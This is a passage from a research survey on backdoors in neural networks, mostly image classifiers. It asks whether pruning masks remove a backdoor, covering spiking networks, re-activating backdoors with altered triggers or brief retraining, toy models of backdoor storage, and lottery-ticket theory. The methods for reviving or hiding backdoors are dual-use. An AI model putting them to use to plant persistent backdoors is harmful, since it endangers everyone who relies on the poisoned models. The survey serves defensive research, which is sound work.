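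Grond's designers also added the step of toning down sensitive channels to older attacks, then applied adversarial neuron pruning. The step raised attack success after pruning for all of them, especially BadNets, Blended, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-blend, but only slightly for WaNet, BPP and the input-aware attack. The designers suggest that these last three change the image so little that they need prominent features inside the network to work at all. If so, the kind of trigger limits how thinly an attacker can spread a backdoor. When there was no defence, the step generally did not reduce clean accuracy or attack success.

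### Spiking networks

In July 2026, *Temporal Poisoning* reported that pruning failed on networks that had not been trained to resist it. The data came from event cameras, which record each change in brightness at a pixel instead of taking full pictures. The trigger changes only the timing of these events, for example by packing a whole recording into a short burst, and keeps the number of events at each pixel the same. The poisoning is clean-label, meaning the altered recordings keep their correct labels.

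The researchers pruned one layer, which had between 128 and 2,048 neurons, depending on the network. They removed about 1% of the neurons at a time, starting with the least active, up to the 4-point limit on lost accuracy. The table gives the drops in percentage points, with the standard error over three training runs.

| Dataset | Network | Drop in clean accuracy | Drop in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
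| N-MNIST (digits) | Convolutional | 4 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| N-MNIST (digits) | Transformer | 4 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| DVS-Gesture (hand gestures) | Convolutional | 5 ± 1 | 25 ± 14 |
| DVS-Gesture (hand gestures) | Transformer | 5 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| CIFAR10-DVS (photographs) | Convolutional | 4 ± 0 | 12 ± 11 |
| CIFAR10-DVS (photographs) | Transformer | 4 ± 0 | 28 ± 27 |

The evidence is clearest for the digit networks, where the burst trigger worked on every test recording before pruning and poisoning had lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. On the photographs, the same trigger's success rate varied widely between training runs even before pruning.

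The researchers attribute the failure to the correct labels. They argue that clean-label poisoning never changes the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons it already uses for clean recordings, and no dormant backdoor neurons form. But poisoning with changed labels doesn't change the weights directly either, and Liu and colleagues found dormant backdoor neurons in networks poisoned that way. Masks have also removed clean-label backdoors from ordinary image networks.

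Pruning has had similar trouble with backdoors in spiking networks when the poisoned examples' labels were changed. In *Sneaky Spikes* (2023), Abad, Ersoy and colleagues pruned 10 to 80% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer. Clean accuracy often fell sharply while attack success stayed high. However, they describe pruning the most active neurons, the reverse of fine-pruning's order. If their code does the same, accuracy should fall steeply. *Flashy Backdoor* (2024) also changed the labels and found that pruning substantially reduced accuracy on every dataset except N-MNIST. Backdoors with small triggers were easier to remove there, which the researchers attribute to these backdoors using less influential neurons.

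*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the failure to the architecture instead. Spiking networks carry information in the exact timing of their pulses, so the paper argues that they need nearly every neuron and that pruning damages the clean task while barely weakening the attack. This could explain failures with both correct and changed labels. It fits the N-MNIST results in *Flashy Backdoor* less well, because pruning did little harm to accuracy there. Comparing correct and changed labels with the same trigger, network and pruning order would help to separate the two explanations.

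Fine-tuning has often worked on spiking networks when pruning has not. In *Sneaky Spikes*, retraining on clean data could greatly reduce attack success without pruning, and clean accuracy stayed high. Retraining was less reliable against triggers that moved during the recording. Fine-pruning failed in most tests where the attacker had poisoned 1% or less of the training data.

In another experiment from the same paper, the researchers froze the last convolutional layer while training the backdoor, so the backdoor had to form in other layers. Fine-pruning, which pruned only the frozen layer, left clean accuracy on hand gestures at 90%, while attack success rose from 79% to 89%. On the photographs, attack success stayed at 100%. Pruning could not remove the units that had learned the backdoor, and fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor either.

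*Temporal Poisoning* does not test fine-tuning but predicts that it would restore clean accuracy without removing the backdoor. However, if the backdoor uses the same neurons as the clean task, as the paper argues, fine-tuning on clean data would update those neurons. Liu and colleagues gave this explanation for why fine-tuning worked on their shared channels.

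## Is the backdoor gone from the pruned network?

A mask can meet both limits for a backdoor-free subnetwork and still leave part of the backdoor behind. Low attack success shows the original trigger no longer works, but some of the units that detected it or carried its signal may remain. Researchers have looked for these remnants by comparing activity inside the network before and after repair, altering the trigger, and retraining the repaired network on a few triggered images. Most of the repairs they tested changed weights, so only some of the results apply directly to masks.

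### Comparing activity before and after repair

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, propose a measure called the backdoor existence coefficient. It compares a backdoored network A, the repaired network D, and a network C trained on clean data:

1. In each layer of A, select the channels with the largest trigger-activated change, meaning those whose output changes most when the trigger appears.
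2. Run triggered images through all three networks and record the outputs of the channels in those positions. Compare the networks using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that is high when two networks find the same images alike. Let S_DA be the score for D and A, and S_CA the score for C and A.
3. Rescale the scores so that A gets 1 and C gets 0, then average over the N layers.

Because a network's similarity to itself is 1, the formula is

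coefficient = (1/N) Σ_l (S_DA − S_CA) / (1 − S_CA)

If S_DA is 0.9 and S_CA is 0.4 in some layer, that layer contributes 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

Zhu and colleagues applied six defences, all of which change weights, to networks with seven different backdoors. The defences were NC, which reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to ignore it; i-BAU, which trains the network against harmful changes to its inputs; FST, which resets the final layer before retraining; NAD; FT-SAM; and SAU. In their plots, the coefficient often stayed high even when attack success was close to zero. It was relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and i-BAU, and notably high for FST. They conclude that the backdoors are dormant, not eliminated.

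The coefficient may overstate how much of the backdoor remains. The repaired network started as a copy of the backdoored one, so channel 40, for example, probably computes something similar in both, while in a separately trained clean network it may compute something unrelated. The repaired network could therefore resemble the backdoored one more closely than the clean one does, even if no backdoor remained. Centred kernel alignment also ignores overall scale. If a repair reduced all the selected outputs in a layer to 1% of their old size, the similarity would still be 1.

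The measure works even less well for masks, because it uses the channels that a good mask is likely to switch off. If all the selected channels in a layer are off, their outputs are constant and the similarity is undefined. If some remain on, the score covers only those channels.

### Altering the trigger

A more direct test is whether a slightly different trigger still works. Zhu and colleagues searched for one small change to add to the original trigger in every image, altering each pixel by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tried this both with full access to the repaired network's weights and with access only to its output scores, using up to 10,000 queries per image in the second case.

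On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the defences reduced attack success to 5% or less in 27 of the 42 combinations of attack and defence. With full access, the altered trigger raised attack success above 85% in 26 of those 27. The exception was the input-aware backdoor after i-BAU, where it reached 21.8%. With queries alone, attack success exceeded 50% in 15 of the 27.

But a carefully chosen perturbation can fool almost any neural network, including one that never had a backdoor. Attack success on a repaired network should therefore be compared with success on a network that was never poisoned. Zhu and colleagues ran the same attacks on both, and the table gives the average attack success in per cent.

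| Network and dataset | Never poisoned, full access | Repaired, full access | Never poisoned, queries only | Repaired, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 | 14.0 | 40.8 |
| ResNet-18, German traffic signs | 53.3 | 67.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 51.0 |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, most of the apparent revival also occurs without a backdoor. The averages for repaired networks include failed repairs, such as four networks on which NC had no effect. Among the 27 successful repairs, the averages are about 91% with full access and 54% with queries alone. The 54% is slightly below the average for never-poisoned networks, although the mix of attacks differs. The gap between repaired and never-poisoned networks is much larger on Tiny ImageNet and is better evidence of a remnant.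 A stricter limit on the perturbation might also give better evidence on CIFAR-10, because a remnant should matter most when the permitted change is too small to fool a clean network.

In slides for the paper, Zhu and colleagues also compare the altered trigger with a general-purpose perturbation. The altered trigger activates the network in much the same way as the original trigger, while the general-purpose perturbation does not. The altered trigger is also quicker to find and withstands random noise better. This suggests that it uses some of the old backdoor. But the faster search supports this only if starting from the original trigger helps less in a network that was never poisoned.

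### Altered triggers on masked networks

Dunnett and colleagues ran a similar test on their invertible masks, which only switch units off. They used German traffic signs and gave the defence 100 clean images per class. The attacker could query the repaired network without limit, see its class probabilities, and compute a separate change for each triggered image. The table gives attack success in per cent, first for ResNet-18 and then for MobileNet.

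| Attack | Invertible masks | SAU | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 61.4 / 78.2 | 0.4 / 44.1 | 58.5 / 58.0 |
| BPP | 19.1 / 28.3 | 41.6 / 26.5 | 43.8 / 44.1 |
| Input-aware | 44.2 / 37.9 | 22.8 / 22.9 | 73.9 / 51.0 |
| SSBA | 98.2 / 94.4 | 70.7 / 67.3 | 84.3 / 94.5 |
| WaNet | 91.6 / 51.0 | 63.9 / 43.2 | 49.9 / 52.8 |

The average is 60% for the masks, 40% for SAU and 61% for FT-SAM. With the altered triggers, attack success stayed below 50% in only four of the ten masked networks, although the paper's text reports half. With the original triggers and the same amount of clean data, median attack success on the masked MobileNets was only 0.5% for BadNets, 0.2% for BPP and 0.1% for the input-aware attack.

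The test did not include a never-poisoned network as a control. The closest comparison is the 50.9% that Zhu and colleagues reported for never-poisoned ResNet-18 networks on the same dataset, also using only queries. The masked ResNets with SSBA and WaNet backdoors were far above that, while those with BPP and input-aware backdoors were below it. This comparison is rough because Dunnett and colleagues altered each image separately and did not state how large the changes could be.

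Recovery accuracy is the share of triggered images that the network classifies correctly. Its average shortfall under this attack was similar for all three defences: 69% for the masks, 67% for SAU and 65% for FT-SAM. SAU's networks sent fewer triggered images to the target class than the masked networks did, but they misclassified about as many overall. Some of the masked networks' errors may therefore come from ordinary fragility instead of a surviving backdoor.

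### Relearning from a few triggered images

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly a repaired network relearns its backdoor. They trained it for five passes through 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The number of images carrying the trigger and the attacker's label was five for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for the clean-label attack. The rest were clean, to preserve accuracy.

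They gave the same training to a never-poisoned network and to a backdoored network repaired with the real trigger. To repair the backdoored network, they had added the trigger to a tenth of the defender's clean images, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned the network on the result. The table gives attack success (%) before and after the brief retraining for ResNet-18 networks with 5% of the original training images poisoned.

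| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
| i-BAU | 1.6 → 100 | 5.8 → 100 | 1.6 → 94.0 | 2.5 → 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 → 100 | 2.0 → 78.9 | 4.8 → 72.2 | 3.1 → 97.9 |
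| FST | 0.8 → 100 | 0.8 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 85.5 | 0.4 → 90.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1 → 100 | 0.0 → 99.8 | 2.5 → 68.6 | 2.6 → 100 |

Adversarial neuron pruning is the only defence here that relies on pruning alone. All four networks it pruned met the 4-point and 5% limits before retraining, so they counted as backdoor-free. Min and colleagues chose the pruning threshold partly based on attack success.

They tested the method on 18 networks with various architectures and poisoning rates. Brief retraining raised attack success to at least 47% in 17 of them. The exception was a ResNet-18 with 1% of its training images poisoned with Blended, where attack success rose only from 0.3% to 0.8%. After three of the other defences, one triggered image was enough to restore the same backdoor to over 95% attack success, so the mask seems to have removed it more thoroughly than they did.

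The contrast with never-poisoned networks is large, but it depends on using very few triggered images. Min and colleagues report that using ten BadNets images instead of five would significantly raise attack success in a never-poisoned network too. The repaired network may therefore need only a few images fewer than a never-poisoned one to reach high attack success. The network repaired with the real trigger is also an imperfect control for having no backdoor, because it was trained to ignore the trigger. After retraining on the Blended trigger, it had lower attack success than the never-poisoned network.

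If a backdoor returns when a masked network is retrained, it could have come from the switched-off channels, even if the masked network contained none of it. Min and colleagues do not say whether the pruned channels stayed off during retraining. They used BackdoorBench's code for adversarial neuron pruning, and the method's reference code switches off a channel by setting its batch-normalisation scale to zero, which leaves the channel's convolution weights in place. If retraining can change the scale, a small step away from zero lets the old signal through again.

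The same problem affects another of their tests. They blended the weights of the backdoored and repaired networks in different proportions and measured attack success for each blend. For most repairs, attack success exceeded 20% once the backdoored network contributed more than half. For the repair with the real trigger, it was at most 2% where the others passed 20%, and it stayed low until the backdoored network contributed over 80%. But if a mask is the only difference between two networks, blending them turns the pruned channels partly back on, so a return of the attack is little evidence about the channels that the mask kept.

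Min and colleagues also tried to revive backdoors without changing the repaired network's weights. They trained a small network to alter each image so that the repaired network would respond as the retrained one did. Across five defences, including adversarial neuron pruning, this raised attack success by an average of 66 points. The attack rarely worked on never-poisoned networks, but this is partly because of how they trained it. An earlier version had fooled those networks too, so they used the network repaired with the real trigger as a stand-in for a clean one and penalised the attack for fooling it.

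A pruned network may relearn its backdoor without seeing triggered images. Lin and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning on clean images can bring the backdoor back after a defender unlearns the clean task and prunes with a learned mask. Fine-tuning on clean images does not train the network to respond to the trigger, so the backdoor must return as a side effect, perhaps because the training strengthens channels that the clean task and the backdoor share.

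In one unusual attack, further pruning activates the backdoor. *Silent Until Sparse* (2025) describes networks that behave normally until a user applies 2:4 sparsification, which sets two of every four weights to zero to speed up computation. Channel Lipschitzness pruning neither activated nor removed the backdoor, and the attack worked after sparsification. The attacker designed these networks to pass an ordinary test, so they are weak evidence about typical backdoors, but they show that low attack success after one mask does not guarantee low success after the next.

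### What a remnant would mean

A mask might remove only part of the backdoor, such as the channel that passes the trigger's signal to the target class, and keep an earlier channel that detects the trigger. If no other unit uses the earlier channel's output, altering the trigger cannot reactivate the backdoor through this path. Retraining can restore the connection, and it may need only a few triggered images because the network already detects the trigger.

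The backdoor might also have had several paths. Suppose the trigger adds 10 points to the target class's score through one path and 4 points through another, while the true class normally leads by 5. Removing the stronger path stops the attack, but only by one point. An altered trigger that adds 6 points through the weaker path would make the attack work again with no change to the weights.

Relearning is possible in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. If an altered trigger revives the backdoor, that suggests a path has survived, provided the same kind of alteration works much less well on a never-poisoned network. The masked ResNets with SSBA and WaNet backdoors are the best candidates so far for a surviving path. Making a trigger stronger may not be enough to revive a backdoor. Min and colleagues tested Blended with a trigger twice as strong as the one used in training,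 and attack success after adversarial neuron pruning was still below 5% in all five networks.

Researchers could test whether the remaining network relearns the backdoor unusually quickly by holding the pruned units at zero during retraining. To measure how much of that speed comes from pruning itself, they could apply an equally large mask to a never-poisoned network and retrain it the same way. If the previously backdoored network still learned the backdoor faster, the pruned units would be only part of the backdoor, and their number would understate how many units took part in it.

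## What does finding a mask, or failing to, show about separability?

Even a mask that removes a backdoor for good does not fully reveal how the network had stored it. A backdoor can be separate from the clean task in three senses:

- It has its own units, which the clean task does not need.
- It shares units with the clean task but has its own weights inside them.
- It shares the weights too and has only its own direction. The trigger changes the network's internal values in one combination and ordinary features change them in another, but neither combination matches a single unit or weight.

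A mask on whole units can remove a backdoor that has its own units. If the backdoor shares units with the network's normal behavior but has its own weights, the mask has to act on individual weights. If only its direction is separate, there may be no mask that works, because a mask can only switch off individual units or weights.

### One backdoor, stored in four ways

An invented network shows the difference and is small enough to check by hand. Its input consists of a clean signal x between −1 and 1 and a trigger bit t, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. The right answer is "target" when x is positive. The network answers "target" when its score is positive, and the score is

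2x + 4t

On clean inputs the score is 2x, so the network is always right. With the trigger, the score is at least −2 + 4 = 2, so the network always outputs "target".

Suppose one unit carries 2x, another carries 4t, and the network adds them. Switching off the second unit leaves 2x, which repairs the network.

Now suppose two units each carry x + 2t. Switching off one leaves x + 2t, which is still at least 1 when the trigger is present. Switching off both makes the score zero for every input. No unit mask works, but a weight mask does. Each unit has a weight of 1 on x and 2 on t, so switching off both weights on t leaves x + x = 2x.

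In a third version, the network never receives x and t separately. It receives only the mixtures p = x + t and q = x − t, and computes the same score as 3p − q. It has two weights, so there are four masks:

| Weights kept | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3p and −q | 2x + 4t | Backdoor intact |
| 3p only | 3x + 3t | Backdoor intact for every x above −1 |
| −q only | −x + t | Wrong on clean inputs |
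| None | 0 | Never answers "target" |

None of them repairs the network. Shrinking the weights instead of switching them off doesn't help either. On triggered inputs p is never negative and q is never positive, so 3p and −q are both at least zero, and no shrinking can make their sum negative. But changing the weights so that the output is p + q gives 2x, which is a perfect repair.

The two tasks are nevertheless completely separate in direction. A change in x moves (p, q) along (1, 1), and the trigger moves it along the perpendicular direction (1, −1). The weights (3, −1) are the sum of (1, 1) and twice (1, −1). Subtracting the part that responds to the trigger leaves (1, 1), which is the repair p + q.

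Finally, suppose that the network stores the same score with a redundant weight, as 3p + 3q − 4q. Dropping the last weight leaves 3p + 3q = 6x, so a mask can now repair the network. Keeping only 3q gives a score of 3x − 3t, which is right on clean inputs and never positive when the trigger is present. This mask also passes the two tests for a backdoor-free subnetwork, with zero attack success, but the network still responds to the trigger, which now pushes inputs that truly belong to the target class out of that class.

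The scores 3p − q and 3p + 3q − 4q are equal for every input, so no test of the network's answers could distinguish these two versions, yet a mask can repair only one of them. Whether a mask can remove the backdoor therefore depends on how the network implements its function as well as on the function itself. It also depends on which layer is masked. If a later layer computed p + q and p − q as separate units, the score would be (p + q) + 2(p − q), and switching off the unit that carries p − q would remove the backdoor.

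It is often unclear which version a real network most resembles. Li, Jiang and Yi assume that their hybrid filters resemble the two units that each carry x + 2t. If the filters instead resemble 3p − q, even a mask on single weights would fail.

### Choosing a mask is a form of training

Splitting −q into 3q − 4q lets a mask keep one term and remove the other. A large network has so many combinations of parts to keep or remove that a mask can produce abilities the network never learned.

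Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) showed this with untrained networks in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*. They gave small networks random weights, froze the weights, and trained only a mask with one entry per weight. Each entry has a probability of being 1, and gradient descent adjusts the probabilities to improve accuracy. They call the result a supermask. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. For the middle column, they also gave all the weights in a layer the same magnitude, kept their random signs, and rescaled each layer to compensate for the removed weights.

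| Network and task | Random weights, learned mask | With equal sizes and rescaling | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 95.3 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Two convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 64.4 | 66.0 | 69.2 |
| Four convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 65.4 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Six convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 65.3 | 76.5 | 78.3 |

Accuracy on the digits stayed at about 10%, the level of guessing, when the mask was random instead of learned. The ability to classify them therefore came from the choice of mask.

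Zhou and colleagues describe masking as a kind of training. They found that pruned networks do better when the pruned weights are set to zero than when they stay at their initial values. They think this is because common pruning rules mostly remove weights that training was already moving towards zero, so setting them to zero moves them in the same direction. To test this, they set a pruned weight to zero only if training had moved it towards zero, and otherwise left it at its initial value. These networks did as well as ordinary pruned ones, or better when pruning was heavy.

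Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, obtained better masks with a different search. They give every weight a score, and the network uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Gradient descent updates the scores while the weights stay fixed. It also updates the scores of unused weights, so those weights can return. In a large random network, Wide ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet with fewer weights.

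Trained networks, including backdoored ones, can also learn new tasks through masking. In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) froze a trained image network and learned a separate mask on its weights for each new task. The masked networks performed about as well as fine-tuned ones, even when the new images looked very different from the originals. *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (2020) applies the same idea to language. In *A Win-win Deal* (2022), BERT, a language model, performed competitively with a fully fine-tuned version after masks removed half its weights. The paper concludes that the subnetworks already existed in the pretrained model.

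Any backdoor-free subnetwork found by pruning was already in the original network, in the sense that pruning creates no new weight values. In the same sense, a random network already contains a good classifier of handwritten digits, even though it has not been trained on any digits. Finding a good subnetwork therefore does not show that it functioned as a separate part of the original network.

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) gives two reasons to think this problem is smaller when masks are used to reveal the parts of a trained network than when they are applied to random networks. First, training has tuned the network's subnetworks to its task, so a subnetwork that does something radically different is less likely to exist. Second, if a mask is trained on the same task, the easiest way to score well is to select the subnetwork that already performs it.

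Both reasons apply to a backdoored network's clean task, which it learned from thousands of images. The mask therefore probably did not create the high clean accuracy that remains after pruning. The fall in attack success is harder to interpret because a mask can stop an attack by creating a new response to the trigger, as the mask that kept only 3q showed.

### What the strong lottery ticket theorems prove

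The strong version of the lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large enough random network contains subnetworks that perform well without training. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) first proved this in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They showed that, for any target network with l layers and bounded weights, a wide enough random network with 2l layers very probably contains a subnetwork that closely approximates it. The width they require is polynomial in the size of the target and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

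*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) greatly reduced the width by approximating each weight with a sum of several random ones. Suppose the target weight is 0.3 and the permitted error ε is 0.01. A random number between −1 and 1 has a 1% chance of being that close, so finding one takes about 100 draws on average. But ten random numbers have 1,024 subsets, and on average about six of these add up to within 0.01 of 0.3. Each extra number doubles the count of subsets, so the quantity of random numbers needed grows only with log(1/ε).

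For a target with l layers of width d, their random network has 2l layers. Every second layer has the target's width, and the layers in between have width

C · d · log(d²l / min(ε, δ))

where C is a constant and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The theorem has these conditions:

- The target is a fully connected ReLU network, and no layer's weight matrix can lengthen a vector.
- Every weight of the random network is an independent draw between −1 and 1. Some other distributions, such as the standard normal, also work.
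- The mask can switch off any single weight.
- The inputs have length at most 1.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the random network then contains, for every such target, a subnetwork whose output differs from the target's by less than ε on every allowed input. Pensia and colleagues also proved that the logarithmic extra width is essentially unavoidable for two-layer networks. *Quantization vs Pruning* (2025) gives a rough template for such results, in which a random network with m parameters contains approximations of every target with about m / log₂(1/ε) parameters, up to a constant. For an error of 0.001, that is about a tenth of m. Researchers have since extended the theory in several directions, including to weights that can take only certain values (*A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, 2026).

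The same random network contains an approximation of every target in the class. If the class includes a clean classifier and a backdoored one, the network contains approximations of both, although nobody has trained or poisoned it. The existence of a backdoor-free subnetwork therefore does not prove that two separate systems had formed inside a network.

These theorems do not apply directly to backdoored networks, whose weights are not independent random numbers. They are also much weaker for masks that remove whole neurons. Malach and colleagues showed that removing neurons from a random network with one hidden layer is about as powerful as keeping its random neurons and training only the final layer. Neither method can efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron.

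For convolutional networks, da Cunha, d'Amore and Natale (2023), in *Polynomially Overparameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets*, proved a positive result for masks that remove whole filters and regular blocks of weights. But the random network must be enormous. In a revised version of the paper, the number that sets each layer's width has to be at least

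C · d⁵ · c⁵ · log²(d · c · c′ · l / ε)

where d is the number of positions in the target's filter, c is the number of filters in that layer, c′ is the number in the layer before, and l is the number of layers. For 64 filters of size 3×3, d⁵c⁵ is about 6×10¹³, before the constant and the logarithm. ResNet-18 has at most 512 channels in a layer. Smaller random networks may contain such masks too, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

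A small mask on whole units is better evidence of separation than a mask on single weights. In ResNet-18, a weight mask has over 2,000 times as many entries as a neuron mask. With that many entries, a search could train the backdoor away even if the backdoor had no weights of its own. A search over neuron masks still has many options, since there are about 2¹³⁴⁰ ways to remove 233 of 4,810 neurons.

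### Spare capacity does not mean spare units

The dormant-unit assumption of Liu and colleagues rests on two steps. The first is that the network had spare capacity, and the second is that the backdoor therefore uses spare units. Manoj and Blum (2021) proved a version of the first step in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*.

They define the memorisation capacity of a class of classifiers, given a true classifier and a distribution of ordinary inputs, as the largest number of separate sets of inputs that the class can label freely. This means that for every way of labelling those sets, some classifier in the class gives these labels and still agrees with the true classifier on ordinary inputs with probability 1. To study backdoors, they count only sets that a trigger can produce.

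They proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor if this capacity is at least one, and cannot if it is zero. Their framework assumes that:

- there are two classes, and neither is very rare;
- the trigger does not change the true label of ordinary inputs;
- the learner chooses a classifier with the lowest training error;
- some classifier in the class fits all the clean and poisoned examples perfectly.

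The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs depends on the richness of the class, the desired attack success and the acceptable chance of failure. It does not grow with the number of clean examples, so the poisoned share of a large training set can be tiny. If the capacity is k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once.

Their main example is a linear classifier with d inputs whose ordinary data vary in only s directions. Its capacity is at least d − s. The invented network fits this pattern because it has two inputs, x and t, and t is always zero in clean data. Clean examples determine how the score responds to x but leave an attacker free to choose the weight on t. In another example, the classifiers have flat boundaries through the origin, and ordinary data fill the whole region around it. The capacity is zero because any change to the boundary, including one that adds a backdoor,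 changes the answer for some ordinary inputs.

Memorisation capacity depends on which functions the class contains, not on how a network stores them. The scores 3p − q and 3p + 3q − 4q are the same function and leave the same room for a backdoor, but only the second has a mask that repairs it. Similarly, two units that each carry x + 2t have spare capacity between them, but neither unit is spare. So the second step of the argument does not follow from the first. Within this framework, a successful backdoor shows that there was room for one, but not that it has its own units.

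### What a failed search shows

Finding a working mask proves that one exists in that network. A failed search proves much less, because it covers only a small fraction of the possible masks. The 4,810 neurons of ResNet-18 allow 2⁴⁸¹⁰ masks, or about 10¹⁴⁴⁸. A method that ranks the neurons once and prunes them in order can reach only 4,811 of these, one for each possible number of neurons removed. The search in *Temporal Poisoning* used this kind of method on a single layer.

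A search can find a good mask without trying most masks. Gradient descent can adjust thousands of mask entries at once and reach masks that no fixed ranking contains. But it finds a good mask only if minimizing its loss leads to one, and minimizing the loss available to a defender may not. A failed search therefore shows only that the method, with its settings and data, did not find a good mask, and one may still exist.

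A network can contain better masks than a search finds, as research on random networks showed. Zhou and colleagues' learned masks reached about 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without rescaling. Later the same year, Ramanujan and colleagues searched random networks with the same architectures and found much better masks. In the deeper architectures, the masked networks performed as well as fully trained ones.

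Searching for a mask also has theoretical limits. Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best weight mask in a random network for all data. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that the search is hard in any particular backdoored network. *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of strong lottery tickets as settled and how to find them as the open problem. It modifies Ramanujan and colleagues' search and reports that the new version finds them reliably, using about as much compute as ordinary training. For the backdoors that have resisted every pruning method so far, it is still not known whether a backdoor-free subnetwork exists.

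Fine-tuning cannot show whether a good mask exists either. If it removes a backdoor that pruning did not, the network may resemble 3p − q, where only changing the weights works, or it may have a good mask that the search missed.

Researchers can prove that no mask removes the backdoor when there are few enough masks to test them all. Twenty units allow about a million masks, which a computer could check for a small network. In larger networks, researchers can still rule out masks that remove very few neurons. Removing each of ResNet-18's 4,810 neurons in turn would show whether removing one is enough. In Wu and Wang's small digit network, removing two of the 48 convolutional neurons was enough. Testing all 1,128 pairs would show how many work, and 48 more tests would show whether removing one neuron is enough.

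### Controls that would strengthen the inference

Random masks of equal size would show whether the choice of units mattered. After removing a backdoor with a mask, a researcher could draw many random masks that remove the same number of units from each layer and count how many also meet both limits. If a large share did, the successful mask would be weak evidence of where the backdoor was. Zhou and colleagues included random masks in their work on untrained networks. Studies of backdoors have tried random pruning at fixed percentages, without matching a successful mask. Wu and Wang's main experiments do not include matched random masks, but their search without perturbations is a partial substitute. It left the backdoor working, which shows that a mask learned only to preserve accuracy does not necessarily remove the backdoor.

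Running the same search on a never-poisoned twin would show what the search does when there is no backdoor. Xu and colleagues ran this control and measured accuracy. Across seven attack recipes, adversarial neuron pruning lowered the twins' accuracy by 1.4 to 4.7 points on average. The drop in accuracy also depends on the amount of clean data. Fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of never-poisoned networks by 3.8 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.3 points with all of it.

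Comparing the number of units removed would also help. If the search removes 200 units from the backdoored network and 190 from its twin, most of the mask probably has nothing to do with the backdoor. A researcher could also use the twin to test how much a mask of that size can teach a network, by searching for one that makes the twin respond to a trigger it has never seen. If small masks could plant a backdoor this way, their ability to remove one would be less informative.

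A search can fail because no good mask exists or because it missed one. Searching with the true trigger is the best control for telling these cases apart. Li, Yu and Yi ran such a search on 12 networks and found a good mask in all of them. Tests of backdoors designed to resist pruning have used the true trigger only to rank units, if at all, so their failure to find a mask is weaker evidence that none exists.

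Using the true trigger also gives the search more power to train the network. A mask over millions of individual weights could make the network ignore the trigger without removing anything specific to it. A convincing test would therefore mask whole units, remove few of them, and measure attack success on images not used in the search. If unit masks failed and weight masks succeeded, that would suggest the backdoor has its own weights inside units it shares with normal behavior, but only if weight masks could not do something equally difficult in the twin.

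Repeating an experiment with different seeds can show whether its result holds for more than one network. Researchers have often done this, though not always with many repetitions. Wu and Wang averaged five runs, and Xu and colleagues repeated the whole process, including poisoning and training, up to 11 times. Even with 11 runs, the estimate that adversarial neuron pruning took 2.5 points from the BadNets twins was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 4.6. Using the same seed for a backdoored network and its twin did not make the estimates more precise, because the two networks still end up different.

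Repeating the mask search on one fixed backdoored network shows whether different runs remove the same units. If nearly the same units are removed every time, those units probably matter to the attack. If the runs remove different units and all succeed in removing the backdoor, the backdoor may depend on a chain of units that a mask can break at several points, and no single mask shows where the whole backdoor is.
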